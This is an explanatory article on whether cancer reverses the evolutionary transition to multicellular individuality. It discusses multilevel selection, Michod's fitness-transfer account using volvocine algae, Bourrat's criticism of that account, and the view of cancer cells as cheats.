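# Cancer as a reversal of the evolutionary transition to multicellular individuality

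## How groups of cells became individuals

Cancer is a group of diseases in which some of the body's own cells divide without the usual limits and damage the organism. Evolutionary biologists often describe it as a reversal of the transition to multicellular life, because every animal descends from single cells that lived and reproduced alone, and tumour cells seem to have gone back to multiplying for themselves. Whether this description is literally true depends on what changed when cells first formed bodies and how much of that change a tumour undoes.

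Multicellularity evolved independently at least 25 times, according to *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022). Most of these lineages form simple clumps whose cells can still live and reproduce on their own. Only a few, including animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae, evolved cells that cannot survive or reproduce outside the group.

### Evolutionary individuals and the major transitions

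An evolutionary individual is a unit that reproduces as a whole and varies heritably in fitness, so natural selection can act on it. Fitness is the unit's expected contribution to the next generation, which is its chance of surviving to reproduce (viability) multiplied by the number of offspring it then has (fecundity). Bacteria and oak trees are evolutionary individuals, but livers are not, because a liver does not produce daughter livers that inherit its particular traits. Michod (2022) points out in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* that tissues and organs are levels of biological organisation but not individuals in this sense.

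A transition in individuality occurs when a group of formerly independent individuals evolves into a new kind of individual. The biologist Leo Buss made this idea central to *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), in which he described the history of life as a series of shifts from one unit of selection to another. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the subject its usual name in a book and an article, both published in 1995. In the article, *The major evolutionary transitions*, they noted that no theory predicts that lineages should become more complex over time. They suggested that where complexity had increased, a short series of transitions in how organisms store and transmit information might explain it.

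Their list, as given in *Early evolution without a tree of life*, had eight entries: replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and protein in place of RNA alone, eukaryotic cells (cells with a nucleus), sexual populations, multicellular life, colonies, and human societies. Critics objected that it mixed different kinds of transition. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that human societies did not form when free-living creatures merged into a larger individual. La, Grochau-Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*, make a similar point about the genetic code and language, which changed how information is passed on but created no new unit for selection to act on. Much of the later work therefore uses a shorter list of transitions in individuality: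 genes into genomes, bacterial and archaeal cells into the eukaryotic cell, cells into multicellular organisms, and solitary insects into colonies with sterile workers.

Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, adopts the biologist David Queller's distinction between egalitarian transitions, in which unlike units join and complement each other, and fraternal ones, in which like units stay together and later divide the labour. The origin of the eukaryotic cell is the standard example of an egalitarian transition. The transition to multicellularity is fraternal, and kinship among the cells is the main limit on conflict between them.

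West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, consider such a transition complete only when the former individuals can replicate only as parts of the larger unit, and so little conflict remains inside the unit that biologists can treat it as a single organism. Some groups meet only one of these requirements. *Melipona* bees cannot do without their colonies but have considerable conflict within them, while social aphids have little conflict but can breed without the colony's help. Similarly, an ordinary tumour brings conflict back into the body, but its cells still die when the body does.

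### How a mutant gains while its group loses

Any group whose parts reproduce is open to conflict, because a part can multiply in ways that harm the whole. In an example with invented numbers, ten cells live as a group, and each does work that benefits all of them, such as secreting an enzyme that digests food outside the cell. A cell that does no work and gets no help leaves one descendant per round of division. Help from the group adds as many as three more, in proportion to the share of cells that work. Working reduces a cell's descendants by one. When all ten cells work, each leaves 1 + 3 − 1 = 3 descendants.

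Now one of the ten cells mutates, stops working and puts the saved effort into faster division. The help available to every cell drops from 3 to 2.7. Each of the nine workers leaves 2.7 descendants and the mutant leaves 3.7. The group's average falls from 3 to 2.8, but the mutant share of the cells rises from 10 per cent to about 13 per cent and keeps rising in every later round. If the mutants took over, each cell would leave one descendant and the group would stop growing.

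Biologists call such a mutant a cheat, meaning a cell lineage that benefits from the cooperation of others without contributing its share. The word implies no intention. Howe and colleagues cite the example of *Pseudomonas* bacteria, which secrete molecules that scavenge iron for any cell nearby. In chronic lung infections, mutants that no longer make these molecules spread quickly because they use what their neighbours secrete without expending resources to make their own.

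### Relatedness

A gene that makes a cell help others can still spread if the others tend to carry the same gene. Relatedness, written *r*, measures this tendency as the probability, relative to the population average, that two cells share a gene by descent. For full siblings in a large, randomly mating population, it is one half. Under William Hamilton's rule, which West and colleagues use throughout, selection favours helping when *rB* − *C* > 0, where *B* is the reproduction the recipient gains and *C* is the reproduction the helper loses.

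Cells that descend by division from one founding cell form a clone. Among them *r* is 1, so the rule reduces to *B* > *C*. A gene in a skin cell can still be passed on when the skin cell leaves no offspring, provided that the skin cell helps an egg or sperm cell with the same gene to leave more. When biologists say that clonal cells share interests, they mean that anything that increases the group's reproduction increases the number of copies of every gene in it, regardless of which cells give up their own reproduction.

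Mutation is the exception because relatedness matters at the gene that affects the behaviour, not across the whole genome. A new mutation exists in only one cell, so that cell's relatedness to the rest of the group at that gene is 0, even if its thousands of other genes are identical to theirs. The cell's daughters inherit the mutation, so the body then contains two clones instead of one, and a mutation that helps the new clone while harming the original can spread among the cells.

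Comparisons across species fit this account. In *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, Fisher and colleagues (2013) compared species whose groups are always clonal with species whose groups may mix cells of different descent. The clonal species were more likely to be obligately multicellular, had more types of cell, and more often had sterile cells. They also tended to have more cells, though this result was weaker. A comparison of living species cannot show which came first, but West and colleagues report that obligate multicellularity evolved only where daughter cells stay together after division. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* instead forms groups when separate amoebae gather into a stalk topped with spores. These groups are nearly clonal in nature, with an average relatedness of 0.98, yet strains that place more than their share of cells among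 the spores still arise, and the species has not become obligately multicellular.

### Selection within and between groups

The mutant in the ten-cell example outcompetes the other cells in its group, but its group does worse than a neighboring group of workers. Multilevel selection is natural selection acting at once among the parts inside groups and among the groups. Okasha (2009), in *Units and levels of selection*, links it closely to the major transitions, because selection may act on both the old units and the new ones during a transition. Whether the mutant type spreads through the population depends on the balance between selection within groups and selection among them.

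George Price, who had no training as a biologist, found a way to write the balance down in 1972. Let *g* be 1 for a cell that works and 0 for one that does not, and let *w* be the cell's fitness. Let *G* and *W* be the averages of these two quantities over the cell's group. If daughter cells inherit the trait exactly, then

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{g} = \mathrm{cov}(W, G) + \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{cov}_k(w, g)]$$

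The left side is the change in the frequency of workers, multiplied by the average fitness in the population. The first term on the right is the covariance, across groups, between a group's share of workers and its average fitness. It is positive when groups with more workers grow faster. The second term is the covariance between working and fitness within each group *k*, averaged over all groups. It is negative when workers do worse than others in their group.

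Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, shows how relatedness enters. After division of both sides by the variance of *g*, the two terms become

$$(b - c)R \quad \text{between groups, and} \quad -c(1 - R) \quad \text{within groups.}$$

Here *b* is what a cell gains by living among workers (3 in the example) and *c* is what it loses by working (1). *R* is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups. It is a form of relatedness that counts a cell as a member of its own group, so even randomly assembled groups of *n* cells have an *R* of 1/*n*.

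Suppose that half the groups contain only workers and half only mutants. Then *R* is 1, the between-group term is 2, the within-group term is 0, and workers spread. If every group instead has the same even mixture, *R* and the between-group term are both 0, the within-group term is −1, and mutants spread. The two terms cancel when *R* is one third, and cooperation increases above that value. This condition is Hamilton's rule, *bR* > *c*. In groups that each grow from a single cell, *R* starts at 1, and selection cannot act among the cells until a mutation makes them genetically different.

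The covariance between groups, Price's first term, can be positive even when groups have no effect on their members. The evolutionary biologist George Williams gave the example of fast-running deer. If a population of deer is divided into herds at random, some herds will by chance contain more fast runners and survive better. Price's first term will then be positive, although each deer would have escaped just as well alone. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, propose to separate such cases by asking how fit a cell would be if it left its group. They assume that, apart from chance and genetic side effects, only selection on groups can lower this counterfactual fitness. During a transition, it can fall to zero while the group's fitness stays high. Michod elsewhere calls this transfer the export of fitness. A fast-dividing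 tumour cell may therefore be highly successful where it is but unable to live anywhere else.

### Two meanings of group fitness

Price's equation as written above takes the fitness of a group to be the average fitness of its members. Another measure is the number of new groups it produces. The two measures give different answers when groups differ in how they divide their cells among new groups. If two ten-cell groups each produce twenty cells, one might release them as two groups of ten and the other as four groups of five. Their members are equally fit on average, but the second produces twice as many new groups.

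John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished the two ways of counting in 1988, and the philosopher Samir Okasha later used them to describe what a transition consists of. In Michod's account of this view, groups at first matter only as surroundings that affect how well their cells reproduce. By the end, groups reproduce as groups, and their fitness is no longer the average fitness of their cells. A growing tumour, for example, can add billions of cells to a person's body while lowering the person's fitness, which is the number of children they can expect to have.

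Not everyone accepts that cell count and group count become independent measures of success. A group consists only of its cells, and very small offspring groups are likely to die sooner or reproduce less, so over enough generations both counts should rank the same lineages highest. On this view, the transition changes which measure is convenient to use but does not begin a new process of selection. Even so, a tumour's cell count would not measure its success, because its cells leave no long-term descendants.

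### Germline, soma and cancer

Most animal bodies contain two classes of cells. Germline cells can give rise to offspring through eggs and sperm. All other cells, from neurons to the lining of the gut, make up the soma, and their lineages end when the organism dies. Cells of both classes occasionally make errors when they copy their DNA to divide. An error in a somatic cell is called a somatic mutation, and it can pass to that cell's descendants within the body but normally not to the organism's children.

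Most somatic mutations have no effect or harm the cell that carries them. A few loosen the controls on division, and selection within the body then favours the mutant cell's lineage, while selection among organisms works against it. Cancer develops from mutations of this sort. It follows the same pattern as the ten-cell example on a far larger scale, but the mutant's success within the group usually kills the group and every cell in it.

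Buss thought that conflict of this kind had shaped animal development from early on. In his account, variant cell lines in ancient embryos forced others into specialised, non-reproducing roles, and modern development preserves the outcome. Seger, who reviewed *The Evolution of Individuality* in 1988, found the argument interesting but doubted that mutation could supply enough variation within a single embryo to drive it. He also thought slime moulds were a misleading guide, because their cells separate and regather, whereas an embryo grows continuously from one cell. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, similarly argues that conflict can have played no part in the origin of multicellular groups, because the first groups were small clones that went through few divisions, so mutant cells must have been negligibly rare. Conflict became important later,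 as bodies acquired more cells and so more chances for a cancerous mutation. If Bourke is right, cancer reflects a problem that arose with larger bodies rather than a conflict present when multicellular life began.

### What "reversal" could mean

Writers who call cancer a reversal make at least four different claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. The most modest claim is that selection among the body's cells becomes effective again. Mutation makes the cells differ, so the within-group term of the Price equation is no longer zero, and lineages that divide faster spread and harm the organism. This could be true even if cancer cells resembled no ancestor.

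A separate hypothesis is that cancer cells switch on genetic programs that they inherited from single-celled or simple multicellular ancestors and that a healthy adult body keeps suppressed. To test this, researchers have to estimate when the genes evolved and measure their activity. Counting winning and losing cell lineages would not be enough. Other researchers start from what cells achieve together, such as building an organ to a certain size and shape and repairing it after injury. They see a cancer cell as one that has stopped taking part in this joint activity and now regulates only its own state and immediate surroundings. In principle, this could happen without any mutation.

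The strongest claim is that cancer produces a new single-celled individual whose lineage no longer depends on the survival of the body it came from. Almost no cancers achieve this, because their cells die with the patient and whatever they have evolved is lost. Howe and colleagues name a few exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, where living cancer cells pass from one animal to the next.

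## Michod's account: fitness passes from cells to the organism

The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod argues that a group of cells becomes an individual when the cells lose fitness of their own and the group gains it. Cells that once had to both survive and reproduce come to specialise in one of these tasks, and only the group still does both. Michod calls this change the export, or transfer, of fitness. In *On the Reorganization of Fitness During Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, Michod and Nedelcu (2003) write that the essence of a transition is that the lower-level individuals must "relinquish" their "claim" to individual fitness in favour of the new unit. On this account, a cancer cell has regained the individual fitness that its single-celled ancestors had and that healthy body cells lack.

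### Group fitness and average cell fitness

A cell's fitness is *w* = *vb*, where *v* is its viability and *b* its fecundity. If either factor is zero, fitness is zero, so a solitary cell has to be able to both survive and reproduce.

A group also has to survive and reproduce. In the model, the group's viability *V* is the average of its cells' viabilities, its fecundity *B* is the average of their fecundities, and its fitness is *W* = *VB*. The covariance of *v* and *b* among the cells is, by definition, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The first of these is average cell fitness and the second is group fitness, so

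$$\mathrm{Cov}(v,b) = \bar{w} - W, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad W = \bar{w} - \mathrm{Cov}(v,b).$$

This covariance relates two traits of the cells inside one group, whereas the covariances in the Price equation relate a trait to fitness. Michod (2006) named the relationship the group covariance effect in *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality*. When the cells that are best at surviving are the worst at reproducing, the covariance is negative, and the group is fitter than its average cell. Three groups of two cells show the range of possibilities.

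| Cells, as (*v*, *b*) | Average cell fitness | Covariance | Group fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists: (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Two specialists: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| One good at both, one at neither: (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 0) | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Each specialist would have a fitness of 0 alone, but together they form the fittest of the three groups because each makes up for what the other lacks. If either disappeared, the group's fitness would fall to 0. The third group is mathematically possible, but Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat (2022), in *Group transformation*, consider its members, which they call "all-or-nothing cells", biologically implausible because a cell with limited energy cannot excel at everything.

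The 2006 paper on the covariance effect calculates group fitness from averages, as here. Another paper that Michod published with colleagues that year uses sums, which makes the fitness of a group of *N* cells *N*² times larger. With sums, the pair of specialists has a fitness of 1 and the pair of generalists 0.64. The choice does not affect comparisons between groups of equal size.

### When specialisation pays

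The covariance effect alone does not show that a group should specialise, because the equation compares a group with the average of its own cells, and specialisation lowers that average. If the generalists in the example could reach 0.5 in both viability and fecundity, their group would be as fit as the group of specialists. If they could reach 0.6 in both, their group would have a fitness of 0.36 and do better than the specialist group.

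Whether generalist or specialist cells do better depends on the shape of the trade-off between viability and fecundity. The trade-off can be drawn as a curve showing the highest viability a cell can reach at each level of fecundity. A curve that bulges above the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is concave and favors generalists, while one that sags below the line is convex and favors specialists. Michod (2007) explains why in *Evolution of Individuality During the Transition from Unicellular to Multicellular Life*. If two cells start with the same fecundity, and one's fecundity rises by the same amount as the other's falls, their total fecundity is unchanged, but on a convex curve their total viability goes up.

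A solitary cell has to be a generalist whatever the shape of the curve. Michod proposes that the curve is concave for single cells and becomes convex as groups grow, because a cell in a large group needs a lot of time and material before it can produce any offspring. The larger the offspring group has to be, the more time and material the cell needs.

Initial effort of this kind can produce the numbers in the table. Suppose that a cell divides its effort between survival and reproduction, and that the first third of its total effort yields no offspring if spent on reproduction. A cell that spends 60 per cent of its effort on reproduction then has a viability of 0.4 and a fecundity of 0.4. Other divisions of effort do little better, and a group of identical cells reaches a fitness of about 0.17 at most. Two specialists still reach 0.25, because only one of them spends the initial third that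 yields no offspring.

The model assumes that a cell's contributions are additive and so do not depend on its position in the group, which limits what the model can explain. Doulcier and colleagues point to filamentous cyanobacteria as an exception. Some cells in these filaments fix nitrogen for the others, and they occur about every 10 to 15 cells because each supplies its neighbours. Michod accepts that additivity is a simplification that best fits the early stages of a transition, but maintains that cells can compensate for one another without additivity.

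The model also assumes that every cell makes the best possible contribution to the group. Shelton and Michod state that it assumes no selection within groups. The model can therefore explain why a group of specialists outcompetes a group of generalists, but not why the cells that give up reproduction don't cheat. Michod addresses cheating in separate models, developed with Denis Roze, in which genes that modify development restrain conflict among cells.

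### From *Chlamydomonas* to *Volvox*

Michod's main evidence comes from the volvocine green algae, about 90 freshwater species that range from single cells to spheres of several thousand cells. They photosynthesize but are denser than water, so they have to swim to stay near the light. Each swimming cell has two flagella, whip-like threads that also stir the water and bring nutrients to the cell.

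The single-celled species *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* swims and grows first, then absorbs its flagella and divides. It cannot swim while dividing because the basal bodies that anchor its flagella also take part in cell division. The cell's rigid wall prevents the basal bodies from moving into position for division while they are attached to the flagella.

In colonial species, the daughter cells stay together after division. Their flagella can keep beating for up to five rounds of division without the basal bodies attached, and five rounds turn one cell into 32. A colony of up to 32 cells can therefore stay afloat while all its cells reproduce, but a larger one would lose its ability to swim before its cells had finished dividing.

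Size has a second disadvantage. Most volvocine cells grow to many times their original size and then divide several times in quick succession, instead of doubling in size and splitting in two. Ten rounds of equal division require a cell about 1,000 times the size of its daughters. Cells this large increase the colony's drag, and Michod reports that larger species lose motility as their reproductive cells grow, but smaller species do not.

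If these burdens favour specialisation, sterile cells should appear mainly in large colonies. Hanschen, Davison and colleagues (2017) compared the genera on several criteria for individuality in *Evolution of Individuality*.

| Genus | Cells per colony | Types of cell | Whether cells leave the colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chlamydomonas* | 1, sometimes in loose clusters | One | Regularly leave clusters |
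| *Gonium* | 8–16 | One | Under stress |
| *Eudorina* | 32–48 | One | No |
| *Pleodorina* | 32–128 | Sterile somatic cells, and cells that both swim and reproduce | No |
| *Volvox* | Thousands | Sterile somatic cells and specialised reproductive cells | No |

The pattern fits the prediction. Relatedness cannot explain it, because colonies in all these genera grow from one cell and are therefore clones, apart from new mutations. Michod concludes that high relatedness is necessary but not sufficient for cells to give up reproduction. In an earlier comparison, the biologist Vassiliki Koufopanou found that investment in somatic tissue increases twice as fast with colony size as investment in reproductive tissue, which also fits the prediction.

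The series compares living species, not ancestors with their descendants, although Hanschen and colleagues consider the simpler species similar to the ancestors of the complex ones. It also shows that cells can depend on the group without dividing labour. The cells of *Eudorina* are all alike, yet they do not leave the colony. Even in *Gonium*, the basal bodies have rotated in a way that suits swimming as a colony and may make a cell less fit alone.

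### The gene *regA* and its loss

*Volvox carteri* has about 2,000 small somatic cells, which swim but never divide, and up to 16 large reproductive cells, which have no flagella. The difference depends on a gene called *regA*. Early in development, some cells divide into daughters of different sizes. *regA* becomes active in cells below a certain size. Its protein shuts down other genes, probably including several that the cell needs to build chloroplasts, where photosynthesis takes place. Without enough photosynthesis, the cell cannot grow and therefore cannot divide.

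Michod describes *regA* as an altruistic gene because it stops the cell from reproducing but helps the colony survive and reproduce. He and Aurora Nedelcu traced its origin to a gene family also found in *Chlamydomonas*. In their reconstruction, the single-celled ancestor switched on such a gene when conditions were poor, which improved its chance of survival and delayed its reproduction. In the ancestors of *Volvox*, the gene came under developmental control and stayed on in some of the cells, so survival and reproduction were divided between cells instead of being separated in time within one cell.

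Mutants without a working *regA* partially reverse the transition. Their somatic cells develop flagella and swim for about a day, then absorb the flagella and begin to reproduce, in the same order as *Chlamydomonas*. The cells have returned to an ancestral way of life in this respect, but they remain in a colony whose wall and coordinated form evolved before sterile cells did.

The change impairs the colony's swimming. In the mutant strain that Cristian Solari and colleagues studied, about 235 cells had reverted in this way. The researchers used video recordings of swimming colonies to calculate the average force each flagellated cell contributed. It was 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ dynes in the mutant and 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ dynes in normal colonies, a difference of almost 40 per cent. The mutant cells contributed less even while they still had flagella, as the model predicts if preparing to reproduce impairs a cell's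 other functions from the start. Michod cautions that the mutant strain, which came from a culture collection, may also differ from normal *Volvox* in other genes.

### What the account implies for cancer

Healthy somatic cells in an animal, like those of *Volvox*, help the organism survive but do not give rise to new organisms. A cancer cell multiplies for its own benefit, and Michod cites malignant cancer mutations as the most notable example in animals of mutations that help the cell but harm the organism.

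In the model, a cell's fecundity, *b*, is its contribution to the fecundity of the group, so such a cell has not regained *b*. In an invented example, a group consists of five somatic cells at (1, 0) and five reproductive cells at (0, 1), so its fitness is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one somatic cell switches to producing offspring for the group, viability drops to 0.4, fecundity rises to 0.6, and group fitness falls only slightly, to 0.24. If the cell instead produces only more cells like itself, it contributes nothing to either average, so viability drops to 0.4, fecundity stays at 0.5, and group fitness falls to 0.20.

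A tumour cell is like the second case, so its success appears in the group's fitness only as a loss. Describing cancer in this account requires a separate measure of how fast cells multiply inside the body.

The *regA* mutants are also an imperfect model of cancer because their mutation passes from one colony to the next, whereas a mutation that starts a tumour in a somatic cell normally disappears when the animal dies. A laboratory can therefore maintain the mutants as a strain, and selection among colonies can act directly on the mutation.

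### Bourrat's criticism of "transfer"

The philosopher of biology Pierrick Bourrat accepts that cells specialise during a transition but denies that they lose fitness to the group. In *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, Bourrat (2015) argues that the account confuses a cell's own viability and fecundity with its contribution to those of the organism. The model gives a fully specialised reproductive cell a viability of 0, which taken literally means that the cell is dead and cannot reproduce. The 0 really describes the cell's effort towards keeping the group alive. Similarly, many somatic cells divide repeatedly as the organism develops, although they produce no new organisms.

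A further difficulty is that if a somatic cell's fitness includes the gene copies it passes on by helping related reproductive cells, as in Hamilton's theory, its fitness is not 0. Doulcier and colleagues compare somatic and reproductive cells to worker bees and queens, and consider it meaningless to call a liver cell fitter or less fit than a brain cell.

Bourrat's other main objection is that biologists usually measure a cell's fitness over one cell generation but an organism's over one organism generation, which is much longer. He illustrates the problem with two imaginary organisms, A and B, that each start from one cell, take the same time to complete their life cycle, and die after reproducing.

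Organism A grows to four cells in two rounds of division and produces three offspring. Organism B sets aside more somatic cells early on, grows to six cells over five rounds, and produces four offspring. The number of cells doubles per cell generation in A but increases only 1.43-fold in B. A therefore seems to have the advantage among cells and B among organisms, as if selection at the two levels favored opposite outcomes.

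The conflict disappears when both measurements cover the whole life cycle. Each offspring starts as a single cell, so A's founding cell has given rise to three new founding cells and B's to four, which makes B fitter by both measurements. In a companion paper, *Levels of selection are artefacts of different fitness temporal measures*, Bourrat concludes that selection among groups is a by-product of selection among their members.

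In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) turned the argument into a proof that covers a wide class of models. Groups in these models can grow, shrink, die and release single cells that start new groups. After enough time, the proportions of small and large groups stabilize, so the average number of cells per group, *k*, stops changing. Since *C* groups contain *kC* cells, a constant *k* means that the number of cells and the number of groups grow at the same rate, and the long-term fitness of cells therefore equals that of groups. These fitnesses could differ only if groups kept growing or shrinking without limit.

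The same paper applies the point to experiments that seemed to show fitness moving from one level to the other. Researchers selected groups of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* over many generations. The evolved groups persisted better than ancestral ones, but their cells did worse in growth tests. But the group test covered a whole group generation, while the cell tests covered only part of one and included growth in broth. A trait can slow cell growth over days and still leave more cells after several group generations.

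### The reply from counterfactual fitness

Shelton and Michod answer that the account has always concerned counterfactual fitness, or how well a cell would do alone, rather than its fitness inside the group. A sterile *Volvox* cell is alive and useful in the group, but it would leave no descendants by itself. In support, they quote a statement from one of the original modelling papers, published in 2006, that each specialised cell "by itself would have a low fitness". They also concede that a 2005 paper by Michod caused confusion because it left out the word "would".

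The reply answers the objection that specialised cells are not dead, but it changes what "transfer" can mean. Bourrat had already considered this reading, which judges a cell's fitness by how it would have fared alone. A person who would have died in infancy without milk does not have a fitness of 0. Likewise, how a cell would have fared alone does not show how well it actually does, and nothing can be transferred from a hypothetical cell to a real group.

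The fall in counterfactual fitness also does not drive the transition. Bourrat and colleagues give the example of yeast that researchers selected for settling quickly in a tube. The yeast evolved to form snowflake-shaped clusters, where elongated cells are an advantage because more of them fit together. A single yeast cell does better if it is round, so counterfactual fitness fell as the clusters improved. But selection in clusters would have favoured elongated cells even if they had also done better alone.

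Counterfactual fitness is also hard to measure. Shaking a culture can prevent groups from forming, and genetic engineering can produce cells that do not stick together, but Bourrat and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a method. Another problem is conceptual. In Michod's model, the trade-off between a cell's viability and its fecundity depends on group size, so these are not purely the values the cell would have alone. Shelton and Michod acknowledge this problem and mention a possible solution proposed by Leslie and colleagues, but do not pursue it.

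The word "transfer" is therefore best taken as a metaphor, since the fitness that cells lose need not equal the fitness that the group gains. Even in the two-cell example, average cell fitness falls by 0.16 while group fitness rises by 0.09. This criticism does not affect the covariance equation, which follows from the definitions, or the evidence from algae that large colonies gain from sterile cells. Counterfactual fitness also remains useful for measuring how far cells have come to depend on their group, and Bourrat and colleagues themselves keep it as a way to detect trade-offs.

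Their paper distinguishes three measures of a cell's fitness, which make the claim about cancer more precise. The first is how fast a lineage multiplies inside a single body, and they recommend it for finding out which cancerous lineages can take over. The second, counterfactual fitness, is how well the same cells would do without a group. The third is the number of descendants over many generations of organisms. Their proof that cells and groups have equal fitness applies only to the third measure and assumes that all the cells are genetically alike, which is not true in a body with a tumour.

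An ordinary tumour scores high on the first measure but at or near zero on the other two, because its cells depend on the body and die with it. A tumour cell has regained the freedom to divide but still cannot live alone. If a transition in individuality consists of cells becoming dependent on the group, most cancers do not reverse it.

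## The view that cancer cells are cheats

A tumour cell draws on a blood supply and a supporting scaffold that other cells maintain, and it uses the resources it gains to divide. Many biologists therefore regard the cell as a cheat, and cancer as a breakdown of the cooperation that holds a body together.

Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues set out this view in detail in *Cancer across the tree of life* (2015). They define cheating as breaking shared rules in a way that gives the cell a fitness advantage. The rules are the inherited patterns of behaviour that keep a body working, such as dividing only in response to certain signals. This definition is broader than the usual one because it also covers a cell that still does its job but ignores a signal to die.

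### The foundations of cooperation and how cancer breaks them

Aktipis and colleagues argue that every complex body depends on five kinds of cooperation among its cells, which they call the foundations of multicellularity. They compare these with the "hallmarks of cancer", a list of abilities common to human tumours that Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg published in 2000 and extended in 2011. If cancer is cheating, the hallmarks should correspond to breakdowns in these kinds of cooperation.

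**Restrained proliferation.** In an adult, stem cells and their immediate descendants do most of the dividing, even in tissues that replace their cells quickly, such as the lining of the intestine. Several overlapping checks keep other cells from dividing. A cell that begins to divide when it should not normally self-destructs or enters senescence, a lasting halt to division. Cancer cells disable these checks or make their own growth signals. This produces three hallmarks of cancer: sustained growth signalling, evasion of growth suppression, and the ability to divide indefinitely.

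**Controlled cell death.** Cells also cooperate by dying. Programmed cell death shapes organs in the embryo and later removes infected, damaged or surplus cells. A cancer cell survives damage that should have killed it and passes the damage on to its daughter cells. The corresponding hallmark of cancer is resistance to cell death.

**Division of labour.** Cells differentiate, or specialise, as they mature. Cancer cells lose their specialised features or never acquire them, and pathologists grade tumours partly by how much specialisation remains. The 2000 and 2011 lists of hallmarks included this under insensitivity to growth signals, since most cells stop dividing once they mature. But Aktipis and colleagues pointed out that some specialised cells, such as the beta cells of the pancreas, can still renew themselves. They proposed disrupted differentiation as a missing hallmark, and Hanahan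 later suggested a similar one called "unlocking phenotypic plasticity".

**Resource allocation.** Diffusion alone cannot carry oxygen and nutrients to the interior of a large body, so its cells need a transport system and have to share what it delivers. Tumours attract new blood vessels with the same signals that healthy tissue uses. Many also switch to glycolysis, a less efficient way of using sugar, so they take up much more glucose, and PET scans can detect this. The corresponding hallmarks of cancer are blood vessel growth and altered metabolism.

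**Upkeep of the extracellular environment.** Cells build the protein matrix around them, and the body must clear away their waste. Cancer cells release enzymes that break down the matrix, including the basement membrane, a thin sheet that supports many tissues and marks their boundary. Acid from glycolysis does further damage. In 2015, Aktipis and colleagues matched this foundation to the hallmark of invasion but could not assign metastasis, the spread of cancer to distant sites, to any single foundation.

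To fill this gap, Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025), in *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, propose a sixth foundation, that cells stay close together. Cells that remain attached after division have relatives as neighbours, which favours cooperation. But cells in a body, unlike free-living cells, usually cannot move away from a cheat, so the body needs ways to find and remove cheats. Invasive and metastatic cells break this form of cooperation by leaving their tissue, although some stay close to one another by travelling in clusters.

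The foundations match the hallmarks closely, but the researchers matched them after the hallmarks were known. Invasion moved from one foundation to another when the list grew, and Maley and colleagues now suspect that maintaining the environment lacks a hallmark of its own. The proposal about differentiation is better evidence for the framework because it identified a gap that Hanahan later filled.

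Breaking a rule does not always benefit the cell, either. Maley and colleagues note that many genes for cooperation evolved from genes that helped single cells survive, for example by stopping division when food was scarce. Cancer cells often keep dividing even then. Chemotherapy targets dividing cells, so fasting may protect healthy cells from it while leaving cancer cells exposed.

### Cancer-like growths across the tree of life

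If cancer is a failure of cooperation between cells and not a peculiarity of human biology, something like it should occur wherever complex bodies evolved. Aktipis and colleagues searched the literature on seven lineages that independently evolved complex multicellularity. The medical definition of cancer requires invasion or metastasis, but few researchers have looked for these outside animals, so Aktipis and colleagues counted any growth with abnormal proliferation and differentiation as cancer-like.

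| Lineage | Abnormal growths | Invasion or spread |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Tumours in most major groups, including corals and *Hydra* | Both, in many groups |
| Land plants | Galls, and broad, disorganised stems in more than 100 families | A few reports of secondary tumours |
| Chlorophyte green algae | *Volvox* mutants whose somatic cells begin to reproduce | None reported |
| Ascomycete fungi | "Fluffy" *Aspergillus* mutants with masses of unspecialised threads | Growth into neighbouring colonies |
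| Basidiomycete fungi | Mounds up to ten times the size of a normal fruiting body | None reported |
| Red algae | Disorganised calluses, and galls caused by bacteria | Galls that spread together with the bacteria |
| Brown algae | Galls, and calluses in 2–27 per cent of laboratory cultures | None reported |

The evidence from animals is strong. Corals have only simple tissues, yet they develop smooth white tumours that grow quickly, lack specialised cells, destroy the surrounding structure and reduce the coral's fecundity. In one study in the Philippines, 39 per cent of massive *Porites* corals had these tumours. Aktipis and colleagues found no reports of tumours in sponges, comb jellies, placozoans or acorn worms, but few people have looked for them.

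Animals may also be unusually vulnerable. They have more cell types than other lineages and more cells that keep dividing in adulthood. Their circulatory systems can carry cells as well as nutrients, whereas rigid walls hold plant cells in place. Sampling bias could still account for some of the difference, because researchers have studied cancer far more in animals than in other organisms.

Outside animals, the survey shows only that growth control can fail in every multicellular lineage, not that selection among cells is usually the reason. Maley and colleagues describe cancer or cancer-like growths as ubiquitous across these lineages, which is true only if disorganised growth is enough to count. Bacteria, insects, fungi or wounds cause many of the galls and calluses, and a normal red alga can often regrow from a callus. The definition of cheating also requires the cell to gain fitness,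 but most of the reports describe only what a growth looked like.

### Finding the level at which selection acts

Showing that a cell is a cheat requires evidence that selection favours it over its neighbours. In *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025) apply the same test to every unit in a tumour that can multiply. The units must vary heritably in fitness, and the differences must come from the units themselves, so a unit that does well only because of its location does not pass.

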